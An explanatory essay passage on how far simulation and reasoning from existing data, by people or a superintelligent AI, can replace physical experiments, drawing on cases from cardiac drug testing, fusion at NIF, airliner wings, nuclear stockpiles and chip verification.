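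In 2017 a group led from Oxford tested this approach on 62 drugs whose effects on patients were known. Its simulated human heart cells classified 89% of them correctly, compared with about 75% in studies using rabbits. The test was retrospective, but it suggests that simulations of human cells can predict a drug's effects on patients better than experiments on another species. An international project co-led by the FDA chose 28 drugs of known risk, using 12 to calibrate a model and the other 16 to test it. Since 2022 international guidelines have allowed companies to submit such simulations as part of their evidence on a drug's heart risk.

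These simulations still depend on experiments. The most widely used model of a human heart cell drew on tissue from more than 100 human hearts, and a laboratory must measure how strongly each new drug blocks each channel. Simulation replaces only the last step, working out how the blocked channels will affect the heartbeat.

### Why glucose and heart rhythm are easier

In both cases, researchers want to predict something they can measure directly in people, cheaply and repeatedly. They can also measure the main processes behind it separately, as with the labelled meals and the individual channels, so they don't have to infer dozens of parameters from one result. They have no comparable list of processes for Alzheimer's disease, because they still disagree about its causes.

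The questions are also narrow. An insulin system takes a new glucose reading every few minutes and can correct its earlier mistakes, so its designers don't need a simulator that predicts a patient's glucose days ahead. For a heart drug, it may be enough to know whether the risk is high, intermediate or low. In both cases, later trials in people can catch errors the simulation missed.

A simulator that works this well on one question can fail completely on a related one. The cancer drug doxorubicin can weaken the heart muscle through damage that builds up over months or years. A model of only the heart's electrical currents, run for a few simulated minutes, would not show this damage.

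## What can be inferred from data that already exist

Every simulator depends on measurements, but many of the ones it needs may already exist. MIRI argues that a good enough reasoner could often answer a new question from old observations, and AlphaFold is an example. How often this could work depends partly on what the existing data logically imply, which limits a superintelligent system as much as it limits people.

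### Hypotheses that fit the data equally well

Bayes' rule describes how much evidence should change someone's beliefs. For two hypotheses, $H_1$ and $H_2$, and data $D$, it can take the form

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid D)}{P(H_2\mid D)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(D\mid H_1)}{P(D\mid H_2)}$$

The odds of $H_1$ against $H_2$ after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the probability of the data under $H_1$ to their probability under $H_2$. If every existing observation is equally probable under both hypotheses, that ratio is 1, and no reasoning about those observations changes the odds.

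Suppose a biologist thinks it nine times as likely that protein A switches on protein B as that B switches on A, and all the existing data fit both possibilities equally well. A superintelligent system that started from the same odds would still see a one in ten chance that B switches on A after analysing those data. If an experiment then gave a result that was 100 times as probable if B switches on A, the odds would become about 11 to 1 that B switches on A.

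The best reply from those who expect a lot from old data is that hypotheses needn't start out equally probable. A better reasoner might know that one is far simpler, or that it fits better with the rest of science. Under one formal rule, a hypothesis's starting probability halves for each extra binary digit needed to write it down, so one that is ten digits shorter starts about 1,000 times as probable. Simplicity is a good guide in fundamental physics, where the successful laws have been short. It helps less in biology, because evolution has left cells with many arbitrary arrangements, and the hypothesis that gene A switches on gene B is no simpler than the reverse.

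Data also rarely support two hypotheses exactly equally. If each of 1,000 independent observations were 1% more probable under one hypothesis, together they would favour it by about 21,000 to 1. People often ignore differences this small, but a superintelligent system might not. To use them, it would have to know how the instruments behaved to better than 1%, and old records often don't contain that information.

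### Rates that the data cannot separate

A parameter is identifiable if different values would always produce different results in the available measurements. In *What Can We Learn from Global Sensitivity Analysis of Biochemical Systems?*, Kent, Neumann and colleagues (2013) warn that probably all large biological models contain many unknown parameter values, and that experimental data may not be enough to identify them.

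Take a gene that produces RNA at a rate $a$, while each RNA molecule produces protein at a rate $b$. The amounts of RNA, $R$, and protein, $P$, then follow

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = a - d_R R, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = bR - d_P P$$

where $d_R$ and $d_P$ are the rates at which the two kinds of molecule break down. If the cell starts with neither, $R$ is always proportional to $a$, and $P$ is always proportional to the product $ab$. A biologist who has measured only the average amount of protein can find $ab$ but can't find $a$ or $b$, however many measurements there are.

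The table compares two cells with the same product. In both, 20% of the RNA and 2% of the protein break down each minute.

| | $a=2$, $b=10$ | $a=10$, $b=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Protein molecules once levels are steady | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Protein after a drug halves $a$ | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| RNA molecules | 10 | 50 |
| Protein if a treatment maintains 10 extra RNA molecules | 10,000 | 6,000 |

The biologist can predict the drug's effect without knowing either rate, but can't predict the effect of the extra RNA. Counting the RNA in one new experiment would determine both rates.

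A better reasoner might not need that experiment if the old data included protein counts for individual cells, not just averages. These counts vary more when proteins are made in large bursts from a few RNA molecules than when they are made steadily from many. In the standard model of this randomness, the count would typically vary between cells by about 480 with large bursts and about 225 with steady production, if nothing else made the cells differ. So a parameter that seems unidentifiable may be identifiable from a detail of the data that nobody has used.

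### Good predictions from poorly known parameters

*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) examined 17 published models of processes such as cell division and the body clock, each with between about ten and more than 200 parameters. It calculated how much each model's behaviour would change if the parameters changed slightly, alone or in combination. In all but one model, the most important combination affected the behaviour over 1,000 times as strongly as the least important. The paper calls such models "sloppy", because many combinations can vary enormously with little visible effect.

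One of the 17 models describes how rat cells respond to growth factors. Its developers fitted 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments, and every parameter was still uncertain by more than a factor of 50. But the data had determined the combinations of parameters that mattered, so the model made precise predictions about the effects of interfering with the cell. Experiments confirmed some of these predictions.

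Gutenkunst and colleagues suggest judging a model by its predictions instead of its parameters, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to simulate cells from existing data. A superintelligent system could fit far larger models to far more of the published data than any human team could. It could also work out which predictions to trust by finding those that hold for every set of parameters that fits the data.

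But the same study weakens the plan to calculate each rate from the motion of atoms. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that matching one of the fitted model's predictions would require knowing each of the 24 parameters involved to within about 25%. When one reaction rate was uncertain by a factor of 1,000, the prediction was useless even if the other 23 parameters were that accurate. The same was true of about 18 of the 24 parameters. A 25% error in a rate corresponds to an energy error of only about 0.13 kcal/mol, while good calculations today are often wrong by 1 kcal/mol. Calculated rates would probably help more as a supplement to measurements of whole cells than as a replacement for them.

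More data of the same kind may not determine the parameters either. Even with 100 simulated measurements per parameter, each accurate to 10%, many parameters in most of the models remained uncertain by more than 100%. This uncertainty matters when conditions change. *Analyzing the Functional Properties of the Creatine Kinase System*, a study of energy supply in muscle, warns that parameter sets that fit existing data equally well can give different predictions for new experiments, as the two cells in the table do. A model can also fit well with the wrong structure, such as one pathway where the real cell has two.

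### Observing and intervening

People run experiments largely to find out what will happen if they change something. Records of what happened when nobody was experimenting can be misleading about this, even if there are millions of them. Suppose a hospital has these records for 2,000 patients:

| | Received the drug | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 180 of 200 recovered (90%) | 640 of 800 recovered (80%) |
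| Severe cases | 400 of 800 recovered (50%) | 80 of 200 recovered (40%) |
| All patients | 580 of 1,000 recovered (58%) | 720 of 1,000 recovered (72%) |

Patients who received the drug recovered less often, but only because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. In each group, the drug seems to have raised the recovery rate by ten percentage points. To estimate what would happen if everyone received it, a statistician can average over severity, $z$:

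$$P(\text{recovery}\mid do(\text{drug})) = \sum_z P(\text{recovery}\mid \text{drug}, z)\,P(z)$$

The symbol $do$, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the treatment instead of observing it. Half the patients were severe cases, so the estimated recovery rate is 70% if everyone takes the drug and 60% if nobody does.

This calculation assumes that only severity affected both treatment and recovery, and that some patients at each level of severity received the drug and some didn't. If the hospital had not recorded severity, only the bottom row would remain. A harmful drug given at random could have produced the same row, so no analysis of that row could distinguish the two explanations.

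Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, apply this argument to AI scientists. They consider whether such systems could use large sets of old observations instead of physical tests, and conclude that these data establish correlations but can't reliably predict behaviour under new conditions without further assumptions. They still recommend using the data to rule out hypotheses and so run fewer experiments.

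Some of those further assumptions are well supported. Engineers can predict what a new wing will do because they trust the equations of airflow to hold for it too. Some existing data also come from natural experiments. Parents pass on their gene variants more or less at random, so researchers can estimate a protein's effect on health by comparing people who inherited a more active version with people who didn't. The method fails if the variant also affects health in some other way.

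Existing data also include the results of a vast number of deliberate interventions, as well as passive observations. A system that had read every published experiment could combine results that no person has ever read together. But most possible interventions are missing from the scientific record. Amodei says biology is short of clear data that isolate one effect from thousands of others or that come from intervening in a process directly. The gene-perturbation tests support this view, since data from perturbed cells helped much more than data from undisturbed ones.

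### Physics from a falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story, Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. In the story, people in a world where the average IQ is 140 notice stars flickering once a second. In about six weeks they receive roughly four million bits, which encode a picture of another universe. Another picture arrives every ten years, and people work out most of that universe's physics from a handful of them. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as "the dominant hypothesis".

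A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the video doesn't contain enough information. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. No webcam could detect this, so the obvious conclusion would be that apples don't attract each other. Many theories also fit the fall, since the ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To measure the attraction between two objects, the physicist Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with a heavy lead ball and shield it from the wind.

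Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky claimed that the system would think of general relativity, while titotal mostly argues that it couldn't know the theory was true. An apple in an accelerating spaceship falls just as it would on Earth, and Einstein started from this fact when he developed the theory. The frames might therefore suggest general relativity to a brilliant enough mind without providing any evidence that favours it over Newton's theory.

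Yudkowsky also accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and that it provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Choosing among a million equally likely hypotheses therefore takes at least 20 bits. A webcam supplies millions of bits per second, but titotal points out that most of them are redundant, because the next thousand frames add little once a system has established that the apple accelerates steadily.

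No real AI system would have to infer the known laws of physics from webcam footage, because they are in textbooks. The webcam example is still useful because a new drug or material may also depend on an effect too weak to appear in any existing measurement.

### Mercury's orbit

Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit is better evidence of what reasoning can achieve, because it is a real case. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that the orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. The modern figure for the difference is 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree. Einstein's equations gave this number in 1915 without being adjusted to fit it.

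MIRI argues that careful thinkers could tell general relativity was right before astronomers tested it on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919. In its view, scientists insist on new observations to guard against hindsight bias and cheating, and a better reasoner wouldn't need that safeguard. Bayes' rule supports this, since it gives the same result whether the data came before or after the theory.

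Mercury's orbit was such strong evidence for Einstein's theory because the main rival explanation, an unseen planet, could have produced a larger or smaller discrepancy depending on the planet's mass and orbit. If that explanation had allowed any whole number of arcseconds from 1 to 100 with equal probability, the observed 43 would be 100 times as probable under Einstein's theory, which predicts 43, as under the unseen-planet explanation. Old data can therefore support one theory over another that also fits them, provided that the other theory could have fitted many other results.

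A second episode supports MIRI. In 1911, before he completed general relativity, Einstein predicted only half the bending of starlight that astronomers later measured. He corrected the prediction by the end of 1915, with no new measurement of starlight.

But reasoning from old data had also misled astronomers about Mercury. Urbain Le Verrier had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later used much the same argument to explain Mercury's orbit, but that planet doesn't exist. Astronomers found out which conclusion was right by looking. Einstein needed little data only because the existing data were so precise, and the 43 arcseconds came from generations of careful telescope work.

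### Too many theories in particle physics

Particle physicists have the opposite problem from the astronomers who were puzzled by Mercury. They have plenty of theories and, as Amodei says, too few data to choose among them. Many of the theories predict new particles too heavy for any existing collider to make. Such a particle, with mass $M$, would typically change collisions at a lower energy $E$ by a fraction of about

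$$\left(\frac{E}{M}\right)^2$$

with both in the same units. If $M$ is 100 times $E$, the change is one part in 10,000. If $M$ is 50 times $E$, it is one part in 2,500. An experiment accurate to 1% would give practically the same result in both cases, and also if the particle didn't exist, so the theories are very nearly tied.

A superintelligent system could look for places where the theories differ more, such as in very precise measurements at low energies or in signals from the early universe. It might also show that some theories are self-contradictory, which requires no data. It could not reanalyse most past collisions, because the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider save data from only a few thousand of the tens of millions of bunch crossings that occur each second.

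### Language models that predict experimental results

Researchers have begun to test how well AI systems can predict results from published research. BrainBench, an early test from 2024, gave language models two versions of a neuroscience paper's summary, one with the real result and one with an altered result. The models picked the real one more often than human experts did. But choosing between two finished summaries is easier than predicting a result from scratch, because the rest of the text may contain clues.

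Any such test may be misleading if the model's training data included the paper that reports the answers. Testing on unpublished experiments is one way to avoid this. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes a study by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative size of effects in social science experiments, some of them unpublished, in many cases more reliably than experts.

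The results are much worse for the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025, with web search turned off so that the models couldn't look up the answers. The models answered between 14% and 26% correctly. Human experts answering questions in their own specialities got about 20%. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice, so someone who guessed among four options and got everything else wrong would score about 10%.

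Some of the models came out in late 2025 and could have been trained on some of the papers, but that would have raised their scores. Stronger models than any of these are now available and may do better.

The experts were much better calibrated than the models. They were right about 5% of the time when they judged a question impossible to answer without the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they judged it very feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how they rated feasibility or their own confidence. Feasibility ratings from experts could therefore help decide which experiments to skip, but ratings from the models would not. The models did better on the questions that the experts considered feasible, so human judgement could help decide when to rely on a model.

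Missing knowledge explains only part of the poor scores. Supplying relevant facts from earlier papers raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average, even though each model already knew over 70% of the facts. Most models did worse when they wrote their own background notes. The models often had the right information but failed to pick it out, and a better reasoner could pick it out more reliably. The experts' score of 5% on the hardest questions may reflect a more basic lack of information, but nobody knows how many of those questions a superintelligent system could answer.

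Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of new data a model needs. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) tested five language models on six datasets. Given 100 examples from each dataset, the models predicted further values about as well as the best conventional machine-learning methods. The datasets were released after the models' training had ended, which suggests that memorised answers don't explain this performance. But only three of the datasets came from experiments, and the others were recent records from bus and bicycle-hire services that had published similar data for years.

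The best protection against leaks is to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run before. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, then asked five models to predict how much each change would improve or worsen the program's score. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time. Its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect linear match with the results and 0 no match. Under a simple statistical model, picking the change it rated highest would achieve on average $\sqrt{0.49}$, or 70%, of the gain from the best change available. Predictions this accurate are useful for ranking changes, but too unreliable to replace the experiments. The study had no human baseline, and the tasks came from old public competitions,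 so the models' training data may have covered which kinds of change tend to help.

Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. On average, Opus 5.5 predicted about 0.61 units for each unit of actual change. Uncertainty justifies some shrinkage, as it did for perturbed cells. But a forecaster with the same $R^2$ that shrank its predictions by the ideal amount would predict only 0.49 units, so Opus 5.5 shrank its predictions slightly too little.

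Longer reasoning improved the predictions of the three strongest models. For Opus 5.5, $R^2$ rose from 0.35 at the lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at the highest, with no new experiments. It was also the only model that benefited from being shown the first 20 rows of the training data along with a description.

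## Where simulation has already replaced physical tests

A model that predicts the right direction 82% of the time can help researchers choose experiments, but engineers need stronger evidence before they cancel one. Simulation has already replaced some physical tests. Aircraft designers test far fewer wings in wind tunnels than they once did, and the United States has kept its nuclear weapons in service since 1992 without exploding any. Fusion researchers and chip designers rely on simulation just as heavily, with more mixed results.

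### Airliner wings

Boeing tested 77 wings in wind tunnels before it settled the shape of the 767 in 1980, and 11 for the 787 25 years later. Michael Garrett, who was responsible for the performance of Boeing's airliners, gave these figures to a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Michael Garrett* (2006). He was arguing for the value of powerful computers, but Boeing (2003) had already published similar numbers, with more than 50 wings tested for the 767 and no more than a dozen planned for the new aircraft.

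Boeing tests fewer wings than it used to, mostly because its designers reject many on a computer first. They use computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the simulation of flowing air or liquid, to compare many shapes, and build models of only the most promising. Each model takes nearly four months to make, largely by hand and often to within 0.15 millimetres, so ruling out a wing early saves a lot of work. *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008) reports that the number of CFD runs rose about 60-fold as the number of wings tested fell. Designers mostly use CFD to rank wings, although Garrett also reported that tunnel results for the 11 wings matched the predictions.

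Wind tunnels remained in heavy use even as the number of wings tested fell. Boeing (2004) planned more than 15,000 hours of tunnel time for the 787, enough to run one tunnel day and night for about 20 months. The programme covered take-off and landing, noise, icing and flutter (a vibration that can tear a wing apart). Boeing also used pressure measurements from the wind-tunnel models to calibrate its computational fluid dynamics programs.

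CFD works best when an aircraft is cruising, because the air then follows the surface of the wing closely. Most programs simulate only the average flow and approximate the turbulence with a formula. The formula becomes unreliable when the aircraft flies slowly with its nose high, because the air separates from the wing and breaks up into large swirls. *CFD Vision 2030 Study* (Slotnick et al., 2014), a report for NASA, concluded that this problem had confined reliable CFD to a small part of the conditions in which aircraft operate. It described CFD as reliable only for problems engineers already had extensive experience with.

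These slow conditions matter because they determine how fast an aircraft has to land. The slowest speed at which a wing can hold up an aircraft of weight $W$ is

$$U_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2W}{\rho A\,C_{L,\max}}}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $A$ is the area of the wing and $C_{L,\max}$ is the maximum lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape. If the true coefficient is 5% lower than predicted, the minimum speed is about 2.6% higher and the aircraft has about 5% more energy to lose on the runway.

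NASA aims to predict this coefficient to within 5%. The leading method simulates the larger swirls directly and uses a formula only for the thin layer of air next to the wing. *The State of Scale-Resolving Simulations for Aircraft High-Lift Applications* (Coleman, Malik and colleagues, 2025) summarises a workshop where specialists agreed that the method had brought significant progress. But it often did worse than the older programs at low angles, where those already worked well. Nobody had yet used it to make a prediction for a realistic aircraft shape that researchers hadn't already used for validation. Groups around the world had worked together on the same shapes for a year at a time. This sped up learning but meant that their collective results weren't really blind, a weakness that protein researchers had avoided with CASP.

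Regulators require a manufacturer to show, for example, that an aircraft stays controllable after an engine fails at a given speed and angle of bank. Juan Alonso, who co-wrote the NASA study, told Aerospace America that for many such cases the simulations aren't accurate enough to replace flight tests, and that nobody knows how large their errors are. Not knowing the size of the errors is arguably the worse problem, because a manufacturer can allow for an error of known size in the design.

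Engineers sometimes rely on simulation because they lack test data, whether or not they trust it. Slotnick and colleagues found that computational fluid dynamics was the main source of data for hypersonic flight, above about five times the speed of sound, because ground tests were limited or didn't exist. For ordinary airliners, Garrett hoped Boeing would eventually test only two or three wings, but he told the senators it would never eliminate wind tunnels and flight tests. He thought computing the noise of a whole aircraft was probably decades away, because short sound waves need a very fine grid and the simulation would have to include the landing gear and a running engine.

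### Nuclear weapons since 1992

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear test explosions, the last in September 1992. It stopped for political reasons, before its scientists had simulations that could replace the tests, and then spent many billions of dollars on supercomputers, laboratory experiments and inspections. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, report whether the weapons are still safe and reliable and whether a nuclear test is needed to find out, and no report has led to a test.

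The directors can rely on simulation partly because they have the records of the old tests. A program has to reproduce measurements from past explosions before anyone trusts it. Scientists also use some of those measurements to adjust uncertain parameters, so a program's agreement with the measurements used for adjustment doesn't independently validate it. A superintelligent system could probably learn more from these records than people have, but it couldn't take new measurements of past explosions.

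Laboratory work supplies data that the records lack. Scientists measure how materials behave under sudden pressure and conduct underground experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Inspectors take some weapons apart every year to look for corrosion, cracks and other changes. One worry was that plutonium might deteriorate with age, which tests from the 1960s could not have settled because none of the plutonium was old. In 2006 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, reviewed measurements of old and artificially aged plutonium and concluded that for most weapon types it should last at least a century.

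The laboratories also keep the weapons close to designs that were tested in nuclear explosions. When they replace an ageing part, they usually try to match the original's behaviour, even if a modern alternative would be cheaper or easier to make. In the 2000s the government proposed a replacement warhead that would have been easier to build and maintain. Critics objected that moving further from the tested designs could reduce confidence in the stockpile and lead to pressure for new tests, and Congress stopped funding the project.

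To judge how much error they can tolerate, the laboratories compare a margin with an uncertainty. Suppose a part needs at least 10 units of some input to work and the simulation predicts that it will receive 16. The margin $M$ is 6. If the prediction and the requirement together could be wrong by $U = 2$, then

$$\frac{M}{U} = \frac{6}{2} = 3$$

and the part should work even if the errors are larger than expected. A ratio below 1 would mean that the part might fail. The calculation shows why a simulation can be good enough without being very accurate. It also depends on an honest value for $U$, which is difficult to obtain when the error comes from physics that nobody has thought of. As the National Research Council's example showed, a mistake in the underlying science could affect every weapon of a given type at once.

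The stockpile is therefore the clearest case of people giving up an important experiment, but it's weaker evidence about the accuracy of simulation. Since 1992 scientists have checked many parts of the calculation but never the whole. Most experts believe the weapons would work, but nobody has a record of checked predictions like the one weather forecasters have.

### Fusion at the National Ignition Facility

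Lawrence Livermore also runs the National Ignition Facility (NIF), where simulation failed badly. NIF fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, producing X-rays that crush a capsule of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, until their nuclei fuse. The capsule is about two millimetres wide. Ignition, by NIF's usual definition, means that the fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered. Simulations had led the laboratory to expect ignition by the end of September 2012. The best shots of that campaign released only a few thousand joules, while the lasers delivered well over a million, and the fuel reached only a third to a half of the pressure needed.

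The designers had left little room for error. The fuel had to shrink to about 1/35 of its starting radius. If one side of the capsule moved inwards 1% faster than the other, it would end up ahead by nearly 1% of the starting radius, and

$$\frac{0.01}{1/35} = 0.35$$

so the mismatch would be about a third of the radius of the compressed fuel. Small bumps on the capsule also grew as it collapsed, and in some shots they mixed capsule material into the fuel and cooled it. The membrane that held the capsule in place, which was thinner than a soap bubble often is, turned out to disturb the implosion much more than designers had expected. Some of the laser light scattered back out of the cylinder or passed from one beam to another, so the X-rays pushed less evenly and less strongly than in the simulations.

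Most of these effects follow from known physics. Designers had simplified them or left them out, partly because simulating a capsule in three dimensions with its membrane and other small features took too much computing. Later simulations that included such features came much closer to the measurements. This supports the optimists, since a more capable system with better algorithms might have found several of the problems before the first shot. But researchers learned largely from the failed shots which features mattered, and they had to measure how much light was scattered. The largest earlier lasers of this kind delivered only a few per cent of NIF's energy, so the predictions for 2012 were a large extrapolation. The laboratory's stockpile work involves much smaller extrapolations.

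Over the next decade researchers adjusted the capsule, the cylinder and the timing of the lasers, learning from each round of shots. In August 2021 one shot released about 70% as much energy as the lasers had delivered. Attempts to repeat it released roughly half that or less, because tiny differences between capsules and between laser pulses have large effects near ignition. A single simulation of the ideal capsule would have missed this variation.

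A group at Livermore therefore set out to predict the probability of ignition instead of a single result. *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments* describes their method, which combines large sets of simulations, a neural network and data from several past shots. The researchers vary the uncertain inputs, such as the quality of the capsule, and simulate each combination. They use Bayes' rule to give more weight to combinations that agree with the past shots, then apply the favoured combinations to the new design and calculate how often it would ignite. The past shots correct some of the simulator's errors, and the simulator helps predict the effects of design changes that none of those shots included.

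On 5 December 2022, NIF achieved ignition, with 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from about 2.1 megajoules of laser energy. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) presents the prediction for that shot. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* puts the predicted probability of ignition at 74%. An abstract for a talk at Imperial College London puts it at around 50% a week before the shot, much higher than for any previous design. The 74% may come from a later version of the model.

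One success can't settle which figure was better, because ignition was about 1.5 times as probable under the higher forecast as under the lower one ($0.74/0.50$). It would take many shots to test whether designs with a stated probability of 74% ignite about three times in four. Still, the forecast was an achievement. In 2012 the simulations gave confident predictions that were wrong. In 2022 the researchers expected a close result from a design that differed only modestly from ones they had already fired, and they had measurements of how far the simulator's predictions tended to miss.

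### New computer chips

Chips should be much easier to predict than fusion because people design every part of the logic, the rules are exact, and small electrical disturbances die out. Engineers simulate a chip's design and check it in other ways before a factory makes it, because correcting an error afterwards can cost millions of dollars and delay the chip by months.

In Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of respondents working on custom chips said the first version back from the factory was good enough for production. In 2024 the figure was 14.4%. It was between 30% and 33% in most surveys from 2010 to 2020, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*.

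Part of the fall since 2020 may be due to how the survey was conducted. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns that recruitment changed in 2024, which makes the newer results hard to compare with those up to 2022. The 2024 and 2026 surveys recruited people in the same way, but the latest had only 320 participants from custom-chip projects. Siemens EDA notes that an especially large number of participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design. The company also sells the software that engineers use to check chips, so it has an interest in showing that checking them is getting harder.

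A success rate of 5% doesn't mean that the simulations are usually wrong about what a circuit will do. One serious mistake is enough to spoil a chip with billions of transistors. If serious mistakes survive the checks independently, at an average of $\mu$ per chip, the chance that a chip has none is

$$P(\text{no mistakes}) = e^{-\mu}$$

A 32% success rate corresponds to an average of about 1.1 surviving mistakes per design, and a 5% rate corresponds to about 3.0. Under this rough model, an industry could remove all but an average of three of the thousands of mistakes in a typical design and still fail 95% of the time.

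The remaining mistakes are hard to find because nobody can simulate every situation. A chip with just 300 bits of memory has $2^{300}$ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and real chips have billions of bits. Detailed simulation is also slow. If a program simulates 100 clock cycles of a large chip per second, it takes about a year to simulate one second of a three-gigahertz chip's operation. Engineers use special hardware to run simulations thousands of times faster, but they still have to choose which situations to try.

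Many of the failures come from interactions between parts of the system. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips in which each block is correct and passes its checks, but the finished product fails because of how hardware, software, power use and real workloads affect one another. Sometimes nobody had specified what should happen in such a case. Logic errors remain a major cause, and participants also reported timing, power and security problems. Harry Foster, who leads the study, doesn't think the data identify a single reason for the decline.

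Chip companies can accept these odds because they test every new design once it is built and can make a corrected version. The first manufactured chip is effectively an experiment, so simulation has greatly reduced the number of experiments, but each design still needs at least one.

### Conditions for stopping a test

The four cases differ in how far they meet the conditions that made it reasonable to give up tests.

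| Condition | Airliner wings | Nuclear stockpile | Fusion in 2012 | New chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | Good in cruise, poor when air separates | Good, with some fitted parameters | Mostly known, but simplified too far | Very good |
| Record of similar tests | Decades of tunnel tests and flights | Over 1,000 explosions | Much smaller lasers | Earlier chips and reused parts |
| Small extrapolation | Usually | Yes | No | Often not |
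| Safety margin | Large for strength | Designed in | Very small | Almost none for logic errors |
| Continuing checks | Tunnel and flight tests | Inspections and laboratory experiments | Every shot | Tests of each new chip |

A superintelligent system could contribute most by improving the equations and the methods of solving them. Slotnick and colleagues estimated that computing hardware had become about a million times more powerful in 20 years, and that better algorithms had improved simulation by at least as much. People developed those algorithms largely by thinking. The benefits could be larger in chip design, because the whole logical design already exists as data. A system that could reason reliably about billions of parts might find nearly all the logic errors before manufacture, and might also notice situations the designers forgot to specify.

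Thought can't create a record of tests, though it can make an existing one go further. A record has to be surprisingly long to justify skipping a test when mistakes are serious. If a fraction $p$ of a simulator's predictions are badly wrong, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent comparisons is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

It takes about 3,000 comparisons with measurements, without a failure, to be reasonably sure that fewer than one prediction in 1,000 is badly wrong. Weather forecasters can collect that many from a network of stations in days, but NIF could not do so in decades. Understanding why a simulator works can justify confidence with fewer comparisons. A superintelligent system might understand its own simulator very well, but regulators would still need a way to check its explanation.

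The system could keep extrapolation small by choosing designs close to ones already tested. That would restrict it to modest improvements, but the inventions people most hope for from advanced AI would often be unlike anything on record. The system could instead approach a new design in steps, testing after each, as the NIF researchers did. Better simulators would allow longer steps and so fewer tests.

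Engineers can often add a safety margin by using extra material. An airliner's structure has to withstand one and a half times the largest load expected in service, so a small mistake in the calculated strength rarely matters in flight. But the manufacturer still has to test that the margin is there. In 2006 a wing of the Airbus A380 broke in a ground test just short of the required load, and Airbus had to strengthen the design. The calculation was only a few per cent out, but that was enough to fail the test. A more accurate simulation would have caught the problem, and a superintelligent designer that knew its own uncertainty could have made the wing slightly stronger from the start. This isn't possible with some products. A larger margin against a drug's side effects usually means a lower dose, which may no longer treat the disease.

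However good the simulator is, continuing checks depend on measurement, because metal cracks, plutonium ages and factories make mistakes that don't appear in any design file. The diabetes simulator could replace animal trials partly because trials in people still followed. A superintelligent system would still need someone or something to inspect the actual object, but it could work out which few measurements would reveal a problem soonest and build cheaper sensors to make them.

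## How much an imperfect simulator helps in finding drugs

Regulators rarely approve a new drug without trials in people, but a simulator can be useful long before it could replace those trials. Chemists can make or buy far more compounds than anyone could give to patients, so drug companies first narrow the list with quicker tests on proteins, cells and animals. A simulator can be another filter. How much it helps depends on how many compounds it can score and on its predictive validity, meaning how strongly its scores correlate with benefit to patients.

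### Speed and predictive validity

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, treat drug discovery as a series of filters. In the simplest version, every candidate has a score from one filter and a true benefit to patients. Both follow a bell curve, and $r$ is the correlation between them. A filter with $r = 1$ ranks the candidates perfectly, and one with $r = 0$ ranks them at random. If a company scores $N$ candidates and develops the one with the highest score, its expected benefit is

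$$r \times E(N)$$

standard deviations above the average candidate. Here $E(N)$ is the average value of the largest of $N$ random draws from a standard bell curve. It grows slowly, from 3.24 for 1,000 draws to 3.85 for 10,000.

| Predictive validity, $r$ | Candidates | Expected benefit | Chance that the chosen candidate is among the best 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.39 | 3% |
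| 0.4 | 1,000 | 1.30 | 13% |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 1.54 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.62 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 1.93 | 32% |

With $r = 0.4$, scoring 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 raises the expected benefit from 1.30 to 1.54. Raising $r$ to 0.5 and still scoring 1,000 does slightly better, and a filter with $r = 0.4$ would need about 23,000 candidates to match it. When $r$ is low, a very high score is mostly due to the filter's errors, so scoring more candidates helps little.

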